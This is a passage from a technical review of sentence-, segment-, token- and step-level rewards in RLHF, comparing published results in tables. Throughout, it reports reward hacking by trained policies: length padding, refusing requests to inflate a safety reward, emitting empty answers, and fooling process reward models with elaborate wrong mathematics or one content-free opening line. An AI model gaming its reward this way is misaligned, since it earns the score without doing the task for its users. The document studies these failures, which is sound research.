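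Wu and colleagues present the weights as a way to customise a model, since some users want short answers and others want thorough ones. The same table shows how much the policy depends on a weight that no rater supplied. The team chose the weights by searching for a setting at which all three rewards rose during training.

### Sentence rewards from response labels

QA-Feedback covers fewer than 4,000 training questions, and most preference datasets contain only choices between whole responses. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, learned sentence rewards from choices of that kind. A segmenter cuts the response into $n$ sentences, and the reward model gives a running score $\Phi_i$ at the end of sentence $i$. The score can't simply count as the sentence's reward, because the model has read everything up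 to that point and scores all of it. The sentence's reward is therefore the change it makes, and the response's reward is a weighted sum of those changes:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(\Phi_i-\Phi_{i-1}),\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j}}$$

The model computes one list of numbers, $q$, from the full response and another, $k_i$, from the text up to sentence $i$. The more closely the two match, the more weight the model gives sentence $i$. The standard Bradley-Terry loss on whole responses trains all the parts together.

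Because the weights are unequal, the running scores in the middle affect the loss, so the labels can shape them, though only indirectly. If every weight were the same fixed number, the middle scores would cancel, the loss would depend only on the last score, and training would do nothing to make the middle ones meaningful.

Because the weights add up to 1, the response's reward is a weighted average of the changes. With equal weights, an answer that gains a total of 0.7 over three sentences gets a reward of 0.23, and one that gains the same total over ten sentences gets 0.07. This discourages padding, but it also penalises an answer that needs ten sentences. If the total change is negative, the longer answer gets the higher reward. These problems may be why the equal-weight version did worst of the four designs that Qiu and colleagues compared.

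They built their reward models from Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which the better response is known. The sentence-level model was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average than the response-level one, and 7.1 points more accurate on reasoning. They then trained policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters, using a variant of the REINFORCE algorithm. They used DeepSeek-V3 to compare each trained policy's answers on AlpacaEval with answers from the same policy before RL. Each cell gives the 3-billion-parameter policy's result first.

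| Reward model, and when the policy was paid | Length-adjusted win rate | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response model, at the end | 56.0% / 59.7% | 71.6% / 69.3% | 467 / 1,587 |
| Sentence model, after each sentence | 60.3% / 71.5% | 78.4% / 75.7% | 558 / 1,447 |
| Sentence model, at the end | 60.3% / 63.4% | 77.3% / 70.9% | 623 / 1,550 |
| Response model, after each sentence | 57.9% / 65.0% | 54.9% / 68.8% | 219 / 1,437 |
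| Token model, after each token | 55.1% / 60.9% | 70.1% / 73.6% | 2,190 / 2,105 |

Sentence rewards could help because the reward model is better or because each sentence gets its own credit. These explanations can be compared in the table because the sentence model gives the same total reward whether it is given after each sentence or all at the end. For the smaller policy, the timing made almost no difference, so nearly all the gain came from the reward model. For the larger policy, giving the reward after each sentence added 8 points to the length-adjusted win rate.

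Token rewards led to much longer answers, especially from the smaller policy, whose answers were almost five times as long as when it was trained with one score per response. Qiu and colleagues call this length hacking. However, on Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult requests, the larger policy did slightly better with token rewards than with sentence rewards, winning 63.8% of comparisons rather than 63.0%.

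Qiu and colleagues measured the quality and length of the finished policies' responses. They didn't plot the reward against an independent judge's scores during training, so their results can't show whether or when quality stopped rising with the reward.

### Why an ordinary reward model is hard to divide

When Qiu and colleagues rewarded the smaller policy with the changes in an ordinary response-level model's score, its answers shrank to less than half their previous length and it won far fewer comparisons. The changes add up to the final score, which should make them a safe reward, but they credit the right sentence only if the model's scores for unfinished answers are meaningful.

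*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* measured how well a reward model's scores partway through two responses predict which one is better. A reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B picked the better response 92.6% of the time when it scored both in full, but 51.1% of the time, about as good as guessing, when it scored only the first half of each. Models built from six sizes of Qwen3 were right between 48% and 60% of the time at the halfway point. Ordinary training uses only the score at the last token, so the model never learns to give useful scores earlier.

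Some of this drop is unavoidable, because the deciding mistake may be in the second half, but most of it can be avoided. Adding two loss terms, which pull each middle score towards the final score and the next score, raised the Llama model's halfway accuracy to 84.7% and left its final accuracy at 92.5%. The same paper suggests adding up the score changes over whole sentences to reduce the noise in single-token scores.

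Noisy scores partway through a response weren't always harmful. Qiu and colleagues' larger policy did better when they divided the ordinary reward model's score among sentences than when they gave it all at the end, both on length-adjusted AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard (61.4% compared with 58.7%). Their conclusion that response-level models can't provide useful sentence rewards fits the smaller policy's results better.

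### Rewards for phrases

A sentence can contain several claims, so one reward for all of it may still be too coarse. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, scored segments of about three to seven words. They started a new segment where the language model's prediction of the next token was uncertain. The next token is easy to predict within a set phrase, but harder at the start of a new one. After "2028 is a leap", for instance, "year" is almost certain, but many different words could follow "year".

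The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the model's prediction for token $i$:

$$H_i=-\sum_{v}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{<i})\,\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{<i})$$

where $v$ runs over all possible tokens. A new segment starts wherever $H_i$ is above 1.75. With natural logarithms, that is about as uncertain as an even choice among six tokens.

The reward model scores each segment, and training fits the average score to people's choices between whole responses. Yin and colleagues chose the average after looking through their data, where the preferred responses seemed to have better segments overall, and they warn that another dataset might need a different rule.

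During RL, however, PPO maximises the sum of the segment scores. Adding a positive constant to every segment's score doesn't change the difference between two responses' average scores, so training on preference data can leave such a constant in the scores by accident. In a sum, each extra segment adds the constant to the total again. Without some correction, the policy could gain more reward by writing more segments than by writing well.

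Yin and colleagues correct for this by comparing each segment with typical segments at the same point in a response. If $p$ is the segment's position as a fraction of the total number of segments, its reward becomes

$$\frac{r-\mathrm{Mean}(p)}{\mathrm{Std}(p)},\qquad \mathrm{Mean}(p)=a+b\log p,\quad \mathrm{Std}(p)=c+d\log p$$

They estimate the four constants from a fixed set of responses. An average segment then gets zero reward, so padding raises the total reward only if it scores above average for its place in the answer. But the fixed set doesn't change as the policy improves, so once the policy's segments usually beat the old average, adding more of them raises the total reward again.

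Finally, each segment's reward is split evenly among its tokens. The table shows results for Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter policy, as judged by GPT-4o. The win rates are against fixed reference models, so they aren't comparable with those from Qiu and colleagues.

| Reward model, and what the policy was paid for | Length-adjusted win rate, AlpacaEval | Win rate, AlpacaEval | Average length in characters | Win rate, Arena-Hard |
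|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 18.9% | 14.4% | 1,473 | 25.1% |
| Response model, responses | 27.1% | 29.1% | 2,164 | 31.3% |
| Sentence model, sentences | 25.6% | 32.9% | 2,626 | 32.8% |
| Segment model, segments | 31.1% | 34.5% | 2,257 | 34.0% |
| Token model, tokens | 27.8% | 26.5% | 1,940 | 27.2% |
| Segment model, responses | 27.2% | 28.2% | 2,079 | 30.9% |
| Response model, segments | 14.4% | 6.5% | 691 | 11.1% |

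Segment-level rewards gave the best results on all three win rates. The segment reward model brought no benefit when it scored the whole response at once, so the gain here depended on rewarding segments separately. Using an ordinary reward model to score smaller units again worked poorly, and left the policy worse than before RL. Segment-level rewards also beat token-level and whole-response rewards on two other starting models, Phi-3.1-mini and Llama 3 8B, although for Llama the lead over token-level rewards on length-adjusted AlpacaEval was only 1.3 points. Neither test included sentence-level rewards.

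Yin and colleagues say that their method doesn't suffer from length hacking. Their length-adjusted results support this in the comparison with sentence-level rewards, but the answers still became 53% longer during training on Phi-3-mini and 85% longer on Llama. They also give one hand-picked example of an exploit, an answer about earthquakes that repeats the same sentence several times. The segment-level reward model gave the repetitions low scores, but the token-level model still gave some of their tokens high scores. The benchmark results, like those of Qiu and colleagues, measure only final quality and length.

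### Details that mattered as much as size

Changing the correction had a larger effect than changing the unit. Without any correction, the segment policy's length-adjusted win rate fell from 31.1% to 19.6%, barely above its level before RL, and its answers grew to 2,446 characters. Using one average for all positions was even worse, at 17.3%. Giving the typical segment a reward of zero wasn't enough, because typical scores change over the course of an answer and a single average makes rewards too high in some places and too low in others.

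How Yin and colleagues spread a segment's reward over its tokens also mattered:

| Reward within a segment | Length-adjusted win rate, AlpacaEval | Average length in characters | Win rate, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split evenly among the tokens | 31.1% | 2,257 | 34.0% |
| Paid in full at one token | 26.0% | 2,666 | 39.1% |
| Paid in full at every token | 26.3% | 1,795 | 23.0% |

Splitting a segment's reward evenly across its tokens gives a response the same total as assigning it all to one token. Although only the credited unit differed, the policy trained with the one-token reward wrote answers 400 characters longer. Yin and colleagues found that very long answers usually contained a few segments with strongly negative scores, and they suspect that a penalty on one token was too weak to discourage the rest of the segment. Assigning the full reward to every token also changes the total,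 because the reward for a ten-token segment is then counted ten times.

The longest answers came from different units in the two studies. Token rewards produced by far the longest answers from Qiu and colleagues' smaller policy. On Yin and colleagues' Phi-3-mini, sentence rewards produced the longest answers, and token rewards produced shorter ones than response rewards did. The studies also defined sentences differently. Yin and colleagues split text at commas and colons as well, so many of their "sentences" are only clauses. The reward rules differed too. Qiu and colleagues took their token baseline from earlier work that adds up the token scores, while their sentence model averages changes in a running score. Unit size alone therefore doesn't predict whether a policy will pad its answers.

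Both studies tried different settings for their segmenters. Yin and colleagues got shorter segments and a weaker policy with an entropy cut-off of 1.5 than with cut-offs from 1.75 to 2.25. Qiu and colleagues found that the smallest version of their segmenter gave the worst policy. The largest gave about the same result as the middle one but made training 19.7% slower.

### Dividing a fixed reward

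Nobody appears to have repeated the QA-Feedback experiment on a 2026 model, with people marking the errors. Newer methods mostly keep the response's score and change how training distributes the credit. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) argues for this approach because one score can rank complete responses but treats every token alike, while local criticism can identify a fault but doesn't show how much it matters to the whole response. It proposes using the score to judge the whole response and local evidence to decide where the update should be strongest.

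Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, apply a similar idea to ordinary preference data. They argue that splitting a noisy score into very small pieces can amplify the noise, since raters never judged anything smaller than the response. Their method first divides the score among sentences. It rewrites each sentence in several ways, measures how much the response's score changes, and estimates the sentence's influence from the results. A bargaining formula turns these estimates into positive shares $u_i$, and sentence $i$ receives

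$$r_i=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}\,R(x,y)$$

A small network then divides each sentence's reward among its tokens. The shares always add up to $R(x,y)$, so extra sentences increase the total reward only if they raise the score of the whole response. Chen and colleagues report more stable training across several datasets, with alignment results competitive with those of other credit-assignment methods. But more stable training doesn't necessarily mean less hacking. If the response-level model gives long answers higher scores, the policy still gains by writing them, and the method may help it learn this sooner.

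Newer models still show that bias. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO with one score per response doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The paper's remedy rescales the rewards within each group of responses. It raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 and left the average length at 1,178 tokens. The method still scores only whole responses, so a developer whose only problem is padding may not need sentence rewards.

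The case for sentence rewards is stronger when a response mixes good and bad parts, but dividing a fixed score among the sentences doesn't fully handle such responses either. Every share in S2T-RLHF is positive, so all the sentences in a response get rewards with the same sign. If the leap-year answer gets a positive score, the claim that leap years come "without exception" still gets a positive reward, however small its share.

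## Can reward be assigned to single tokens?

A policy chooses one token at a time, so the most direct feedback would be a reward for each choice. One score for a whole response gives much less guidance. Chen and colleagues point out that in PPO, nearly every token gets an update of the same sign if the value model's predictions are much smaller than the final score. GRPO applies same-sign updates across a response by design, which is why "without exception" was credited along with "4 days" in the leap-year answer.

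*Redistributing Token-Level Rewards from Sequence-Level Feedback*, an anonymous journal submission, gives a simpler example. A policy is asked whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse and answers that yes, he did. The reward model scores the answer 0.8. Standard RLHF assigns all of that reward to the last token of the response, so "yes" gets no direct reward even though it answers the question.

However, "Yes" would be wrong if the question were about Bugs Bunny. A token's value depends on the question, the text before it and sometimes the text after it. People also can't label enough tokens to be useful. QA-Feedback has a few thousand answers of about 100 tokens each, so labelling every token would take several hundred thousand judgements. *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between fine detail, accuracy and the cost of annotation.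 Developers therefore derive token scores from cheaper sources.

### Scores from edits and rewritings

If two versions of a response differ in only a few words, the improvement lies in those words. Xu and colleagues built their token-level reward model on such edits, and nearly all of their gain in quality came from the edited data. PPO also reached its best performance in two hours instead of four, but the four-hour run used ordinary preference data, so the speedup could have come from the edits rather than the token rewards.

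A policy could exploit a mismatch in Xu and colleagues' method. Their reward model learns from the average token score, while PPO trains the policy on the sum, which can reward extra length. Yin and colleagues corrected for the same mismatch in their segment rewards, but Xu and colleagues describe no correction.

The other weakness appears when an edit changes the length of the response. The unchanged tokens then stay in the loss, multiplied by

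$$\frac{1}{T_{\text{edited}}}-\frac{1}{T_{\text{original}}}$$

Training changes the scores of words that the editor left alone, regardless of what those words are. It lowers their scores if the edited version is longer, because this factor is then negative, and raises them if the edited version is shorter.

Zhou and colleagues use ordinary preference pairs and train a reward model that writes text instead of a number. Given a rejected response, it learns to write the preferred one. Given the preferred response, it learns to copy it. During RL, the model rewrites each of the policy's responses, and a comparison of the two texts gives the token scores:

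1. Each token scores +1 until the response first differs from the rewriting.
2. From there on, the reward model reads the response up to each point and predicts the next token. The policy's token scores −1 if it differs from the prediction and 0 if it matches.

Suppose the leap-year claim is rewritten as "Leap years come every four years, with some exceptions." The words up to the comma score +1 each, and "without" scores −1. "Exception" probably scores 0, because it is the obvious word after "without". This penalizes the word where the sentence went wrong, which is hard to do when judging each word in isolation. But the comparison is sensitive to wording. If the rewriting began "Leap years occur", the harmless word "come" would score −1, and no later word could score above 0.

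To test whether the timing of the reward matters, Zhou and colleagues trained one policy with these scores given token by token and another with their sum given at the end. They used dialogue summaries and a safety dataset with harmful requests. Each cell gives the result for Gemma-2B first, then Llama2-7B.

| Reward | Win rate, summaries | Length, summaries | Win rate, safety | Helpfulness score, safety dataset |
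|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 50% / 50% | 147 / 147 | 50% / 50% | −3.5 / −2.7 |
| Ordinary reward model, at the end | 61% / 54% | 162 / 164 | 59% / 60% | −9.6 / −12.2 |
| Rewriting model, at the end | 80% / 78% | 145 / 144 | 71% / 64% | −9.2 / −8.2 |
| Rewriting model, at each token | 83% / 81% | 149 / 145 | 88% / 81% | −4.1 / −4.0 |

In the safety results, policies trained with the ordinary reward model hacked the reward by learning to refuse requests. Their safety reward rose, while their helpfulness, as scored by a separate model, collapsed. With the rewriting model, distributing the same total reward token by token avoided most of that collapse.

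This suggests that the unit that receives the reward can affect hacking even when the objective stays the same. The size of the rewards could also explain the result, because many +1 scores can add up to a large reward, and large rewards make PPO's value model harder to train. The benefit was also not general. Zhou and colleagues compared both versions with ordinary PPO on three tasks and two models. Rewarding each token raised the win rate by 13.6 percentage points for Gemma-2B on safety, but changed it by between −0.8 and +4.0 points in the other five comparisons.

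### Dividing up the response's score

A developer can also keep the usual reward model and divide its score among the tokens. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this with attention weights, which determine how much a language model draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one. They take the weights from the reward model's last layer at the point where it produces the score, average them, and rescale them to add up to 1 over the response. If token $t$ has weight $\alpha_t$, it receives

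$$r_t = b\,\alpha_t\,R(x,y)$$

and the final token also receives the remaining $(1-b)R(x,y)$. The developer chooses $b$ between 0 and 1. The reward model has already computed the weights, so the method costs almost nothing.

Chan and colleagues prove that dividing the reward among tokens leaves the best policy unchanged, by showing that the token rewards are a form of potential-based shaping. A shorter proof is that the token rewards for any response add up to $R(x,y)$, so every response keeps its original total.

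Attention shows which tokens influenced the score, but not whether they raised or lowered it. Suppose the reward model attends strongly to the false claim about leap years and lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.8. The false words then receive a large share of a positive reward. *SCAR* (2025) makes the related criticism that attention is only a rough guide to importance, and uses Shapley values instead. A Shapley value is the average change in the total when one contributor joins different combinations of the others, so text that lowers the score can get a negative value.

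*Redistributing Token-Level Rewards from Sequence-Level Feedback* gives each token a reward equal to the change it makes to the reward model's running score. In the Disney example, "Yes" gets 0.40 and the other tokens get between −0.02 and 0.10, for a total of 0.8. The experiments compared this method with ordinary PPO and attention-based credit on question answering, with GPT-4 judging the answers against the starting model's.

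| Starting model | Reward method | Reward-model score | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | At the end | 1.46 | 33.5% | 31.5% |
| LLaMA-7B | Attention weights | −0.43 | 28.5% | 31.5% |
| LLaMA-7B | Changes in running score | 3.48 | 59.5% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | At the end | 3.97 | 38.0% | 25.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Attention weights | 2.48 | 28.0% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Changes in running score | 5.63 | 44.5% | 31.5% |

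Attention-based credit did worse than ordinary PPO on both models, although Chan and colleagues had reported faster and more stable learning in their own experiments. The developers of a rival method made this comparison and ran the attention baseline themselves.

The Llama 3 results also show that better credit assignment can raise the reward without a matching gain in quality. Rewarding changes in the running score added 1.7 points to the reward-model score, but the margin of wins over losses rose only from 12.5 to 13 points. On the older LLaMA model, the same method improved both. Only finished policies were compared, so the results don't show whether quality on Llama 3 had peaked earlier in training.

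### Rewards hidden in the policy's probabilities

DPO trains a policy on pairs of whole responses without a separate reward model. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that the resulting policy nevertheless contains a reward for every token.

Let $s_t$ be the text before token $y_t$, and let $V^*(s_t)$ be the most reward the policy can expect from that point on, after paying the drift penalty. For the best possible policy $\pi^*$, the probability of each token depends on how its expected outcome $Q^*$ compares with $V^*$:

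$$\tau\log\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)=Q^*(s_t,y_t)-V^*(s_t)$$

The expected outcome consists of the token's own reward, its part of the drift penalty and the value of the text that results:

$$Q^*(s_t,y_t)=r(s_t,y_t)+\tau\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})$$

Substituting this into the first equation gives

$$\tau\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,y_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

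The left side is the implicit reward, which anyone with both models can compute. It equals the token's true reward plus the change the token makes to the policy's expected future reward.

Suppose the starting model has written "Leap years come every four years," and is equally likely to continue with "with exceptions" or "without exception". The first word of the continuation determines the second. The true reward is given only at the end, and is 1 for the correct version and 0 for the false one. With $\tau=1$, the best policy writes "with" 73% of the time and "without" 27% of the time.

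| Token | Starting probability | Best policy's probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "with" | 50% | 73% | +0.38 |
| "exceptions", after "with" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| "without" | 50% | 27% | −0.62 |
| "exception", after "without" | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The implicit rewards of the two versions differ by exactly 1, as the true rewards do, but the implicit rewards fall on the word that determines the true reward.

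This is exact only for the optimal policy. A trained policy approximates the optimal one, and DPO's loss compares only the total rewards of two responses, so the labels don't directly check any single token's reward. Rafailov and colleagues also show that every language model is optimal for some set of token rewards, so the existence of implicit rewards is not evidence that they match what people want.

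Implicit rewards may depend too much on exact wording. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) derives how training on one response changes the implicit reward of another. The formula compares the two responses token by token, so training on a response may not raise the reward of a paraphrase.

Later methods use implicit rewards in a second round of training. Reinforced Token Optimization, proposed in 2024, uses a DPO-trained model to supply token rewards for PPO. Chen and colleagues object that this method inherits DPO's weaknesses as a model of preferences. PPO also makes those weaknesses matter more, because the policy now generates new text to maximise the implicit rewards.

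### Which methods change the objective

The table compares each method with paying an ordinary reward model's score at the end, assuming that the algorithm doesn't discount later rewards.

| Source of token rewards | What they add up to | Can the best policy change? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | The response's score | No |
| Shapley values | The response's score, apart from a constant for the prompt | No |
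| Changes in a running score | The response's score minus the prompt's score | No |
| Scores learned from edits | A new total | Yes |
| Comparison with a rewriting | A new total | Yes |
| Log-probability ratios from a separate model | That model's implicit score for the response | Yes |

Methods that only redistribute the reward model's score among tokens keep every hack that already raises that score. New rewards can remove an old hack, as the rewriting model did with long summaries, but they can also introduce others.

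### What S2T-RLHF tested

Chen and colleagues argue that pushing every token the same way with one score raises the risk of reward hacking, because a few tokens or patterns with a strong influence on the reward model can dominate the update. They also expect that dividing the reward very finely would amplify noise, so their method, S2T-RLHF, divides it among sentences first and then among tokens.

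To estimate a sentence's influence, the method scores up to three versions of the response, each with one word of that sentence deleted. The bargaining formula then sets the sentence's share, and the small network sets each token's share. A token's weight $w_t$ is its own share multiplied by its sentence's share.

In practice, the method applies these weights to the advantage of the whole response, $A$:

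$$A_t=A\left[(1-\lambda)+\lambda\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{w_t}{\bar w}\right)\right]$$

Here $\bar w$ is the average weight, $\lambda$ sets how strongly the weights matter, and the clip limits extreme values. If $A$ is 0.3 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, a token with a fifth of the average weight gets 0.18 and one with twice the average gets 0.45. The bracket can't be negative, so the weights change the size of the updates but not their shared sign, which Chen and colleagues identify as a risk. Ordinary PPO with a good value model can give a false sentence a negative advantage even when the response has a good score.

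Keeping the total reward the same also doesn't guarantee that training with this shortcut has the same best policy. The usual guarantee assumes that each token gets credit for its own share of the reward and all later shares, but here each token gets credit only for its own.

In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B with PPO on a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, using a 2-billion-parameter reward model. They compared the full method with versions that used only the sentence shares or only the token shares. GPT-4o-mini judged the resulting policies against one trained with ordinary RLHF.

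| Method | Wins | Losses | Average change in objective per step, first 1,000 steps | Drift, steps 5,000–6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | – | – | 0.0113 | 0.0052 |
| Sentence shares only | 48.5% | 39.1% | 0.0013 | 0.0062 |
| Token shares only | 51.4% | 38.8% | 0.0062 | 0.0090 |
| Both | 53.3% | 38.3% | 0.0010 | 0.0084 |

The full method also beat ordinary RLHF when the policy was Gemma-2-2B (58.1% to 28.4%) or Qwen3-4B (56.8% to 29.8%). Its lead over other ways of dividing the score was smaller. With a larger reward model as the judge, it beat attention-based credit by 48.7% to 43.8% and SCAR by 45.8% to 44.1% on the main dataset. Across five datasets, it lost to attention-based credit on two and to SCAR on one.

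The evidence on stability is weak. The gaps between the versions' average early changes in the objective are all smaller than the reported spreads, which range from 0.013 to 0.034, even though the averages look very different. The token-only version drifted furthest from the starting model, which is consistent with the warning about dividing text too finely. But it beat ordinary RLHF by a slightly larger margin than the sentence-only version did.

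These comparisons also don't isolate the size of the unit. The sentence-only version divides the score among sentences by bargaining, then splits each share evenly within the sentence. The token-only version gives every sentence an equal share and uses the token network to divide it. The two versions therefore differ in how they calculate shares as well as where they apply them, and the calculation matters. When Chen and colleagues kept the token network but set the sentence shares by length rather than equally, the early change in the objective fell from 0.0062 to 0.0023. Their two judges also disagreed about which version fell further short of the full method. GPT-4o-mini preferred the full method to the sentence-only version by 19 points and to the token-only version by about 7, while the larger reward model gave margins of about 5 and 9.

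The claim about hacking remains a conjecture because Chen and colleagues didn't track an independent measure of quality against the reward during training. In one run with a high learning rate, attention-based credit and SCAR collapsed, and their rewards fell below zero. That shows instability rather than reward hacking, which would have raised the reward.

### Failures with token rewards

In the clearest measured failure, Zhou and colleagues removed the positive scores and kept only the penalties. After training, 68.5% of the Gemma-2B policy's responses were empty, and so were 86% of the Llama2-7B policy's. They suspect that writing nothing was easier to learn than good wording. An empty response also earned the highest possible reward, because every token scored −1 or 0.

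Token rewards can also lead to very long answers, as they did with Qiu and colleagues' smaller policy, but Yin and colleagues' results show that this doesn't always happen.

A more intuitive worry is that a policy will repeat words that score well. If "because" added 0.2 to the reward wherever it appeared, using it five times would add 1. However, token-level reward models usually read the preceding text, so they can give the fifth "because" a lower score than the first. This can fail, as it did for the earthquake answer in Yin and colleagues' paper. That example doesn't show that training made repetition more common.

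Repetition also occurs without token rewards. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on creative writing, with rewards from a judge. A standard rubric method raised a measure of repeated phrases from 11.5 to 13.6, while the paper's own method lowered it to 7.5. One story from the standard method had a string of stray symbols in the middle of a sentence, so a flaw can affect only a few tokens even when the judge scores the whole text.

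### Grouping tokens into larger actions

Some methods still score the whole response but assign credit to units larger than a token. *MA-RLHF* (2024) treats a run of tokens as one "macro action", so there are fewer decisions between the start of a response and its final score.

Grouping tokens can help because of how PPO usually calculates advantages. When the final score differs from the value model's prediction, PPO passes the difference back through the response, shrinking it at each step. With the setting that Chen and colleagues used, 95% of it remains after each step. In a 45-token answer, the first token receives $0.95^{44}$ of the difference, or about 10%. If PPO treats the same answer as nine groups of five tokens, the first group receives $0.95^{8}$, or about 66%.

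Grouping tokens leaves the total reward unchanged, so the old hacks still raise it. Grouping also makes credit assignment less precise, because every token in a group gets the same advantage. In the group "every four years, without", the harmless words get the same advantage as the one that makes the claim false. Chen and colleagues criticise the predefined groups in MA-RLHF for being too coarse to adapt to meaning. Their own method groups tokens by sentence, and Yin and colleagues use the language model's uncertainty to set the boundaries, but they also give each segment a new score. A direct test of grouping would keep the reward model and the total reward fixed, change only the size of the groups, and track an independent measure of quality throughout training.

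## What do step-level reward models fail to see?

A reader can usually check whether a step in a calculation follows from the steps before it, which is hard to do for a single token. A process reward model (PRM) learns to make this check. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers in math word problems. According to *AutoPRM* (2024), they counted a step as a serious error if its reasoning was incorrect or if the solution could no longer be correct unless that step was changed.

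In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) collected step labels on a much larger scale. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or about 11 per solution. A positive label means the step is correct and reasonable, and labellers could mark ambiguous steps as neutral. According to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025), about 5% of the data came from a random sample, while for the rest, the current version of the PRM ranked several solutions to each problem and labellers saw the most convincing ones with wrong answers.

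The labels therefore concentrate on mistakes that an earlier version of the reward model missed. But the solutions came from a model that wasn't being trained against the PRM, so probably few of them are empty, evasive or full of filler.

### Correct so far, or likely to succeed

A high step score can mean either that the step is correct or that the solution is likely to succeed from there. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts recent process reward models into these two groups.

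Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, labelled steps for likely success by having a 7-billion-parameter model finish each solution eight times from every step. They labelled a step correct if any of the eight attempts reached the right answer. If the model recovers from a mistake 20% of the time, the faulty step still has an 83% chance of being labelled correct. A sound step can also be mislabelled on a hard problem: if the model succeeds only 5% of the time from that step, the step has a 66% chance of being labelled incorrect.

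Neither kind of score measures what a step contributes. Suppose the policy opens the leap-year calculation with "Let's count the days carefully." The sentence contains no mistake, so a PRM for correctness should score it highly. If the policy's chance of success was 90% before the sentence, it is still about 90% afterward, so a PRM for likely success gives the step about 0.9. The step's contribution is the change in the chance of success, which is about zero.

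Asking labellers about contribution directly may not help much. *PRO-Step* (2026) used an AI model's labels to train a PRM for systems that search for documents before they answer, then compared those labels with a frontier model's. Agreement (kappa) was 0.82 on steps that gave an answer and 0.52 on searches, but only 0.12 on reasoning steps, where the models had to judge whether the step provided new, useful information. Reasoning steps made up a tenth of the audit, so the 0.12 is a rough estimate.

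Correctness labels can also miss a recovery from an error. *AutoPRM* labelled every step after the first serious error as incorrect, including any step that fixed the error. A PRM trained to predict the likelihood of success can raise its score after a correction if its labels are accurate enough to show the difference.

### Choosing solutions and training on scores

Liu and colleagues conclude that, on problems with many steps, PRMs are often better than outcome reward models at choosing among finished solutions, but that their advantage in RL is much less clear. They also warn that a reward model's accuracy on a test set may not predict how well it works in training.

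Choosing among responses requires less accurate scores than training does. If one response in 100,000 is an empty remark that the PRM scores higher than any real solution, a developer who picks the best of 100 responses will get such a remark on about one problem in a thousand. Training can make these remarks common, even if the first few batches contain none. A response that skips one risky calculation may score slightly higher than the others in its batch, so the policy learns to write more like it, and the next batch contains responses that skip more.

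Pan and colleagues add that as the policy changes, it produces texts increasingly unlike the reward model's training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) measured this effect in an agent, using a PRM trained on 10,000 recorded attempts. As the agent's training went on, the process reward on validation tasks kept rising, but the share of tasks completed rose and then fell, as in the overoptimisation curves for whole responses. The paper suggests that either the policy had drifted too far from the PRM's training attempts or there were too few of them.

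### A policy trained only on step scores

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of what a PRM misses. They used two public PRMs, one for each meaning of a step score. The Skywork model estimates the chance of success after each step, so they used its last score as the reward for the response. The Qwen model is designed to find the first error, so they used its lowest score.

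The policy was a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. It trained with GRPO on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a difficult American school competition, and its only reward was the PRM's score.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the policy learned to write elaborate but incorrect mathematics. Its reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while its accuracy peaked at 3–4%.

To find out how much of the higher reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems rephrased without changing the mathematics.

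| Solutions to AIME 2025 problems | Average Skywork reward |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The paper attributes the remaining 57% to content, but accuracy on the training problems had barely moved, so this doesn't show that the reasoning improved. A rephrased solution keeps its length, order and kinds of steps, and the PRM may reward any of these.

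The Qwen PRM failed much faster. Within 100 training steps the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%, because the policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That line contains no error for the PRM to detect. Once every response in a group has the same score, GRPO's advantages are all zero, so the scores no longer move the policy toward a different response. Cheng and colleagues had seen the same kind of collapse under the minimum rule, when their policy replied to problems with "Thank you".

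### What the two models could and couldn't detect

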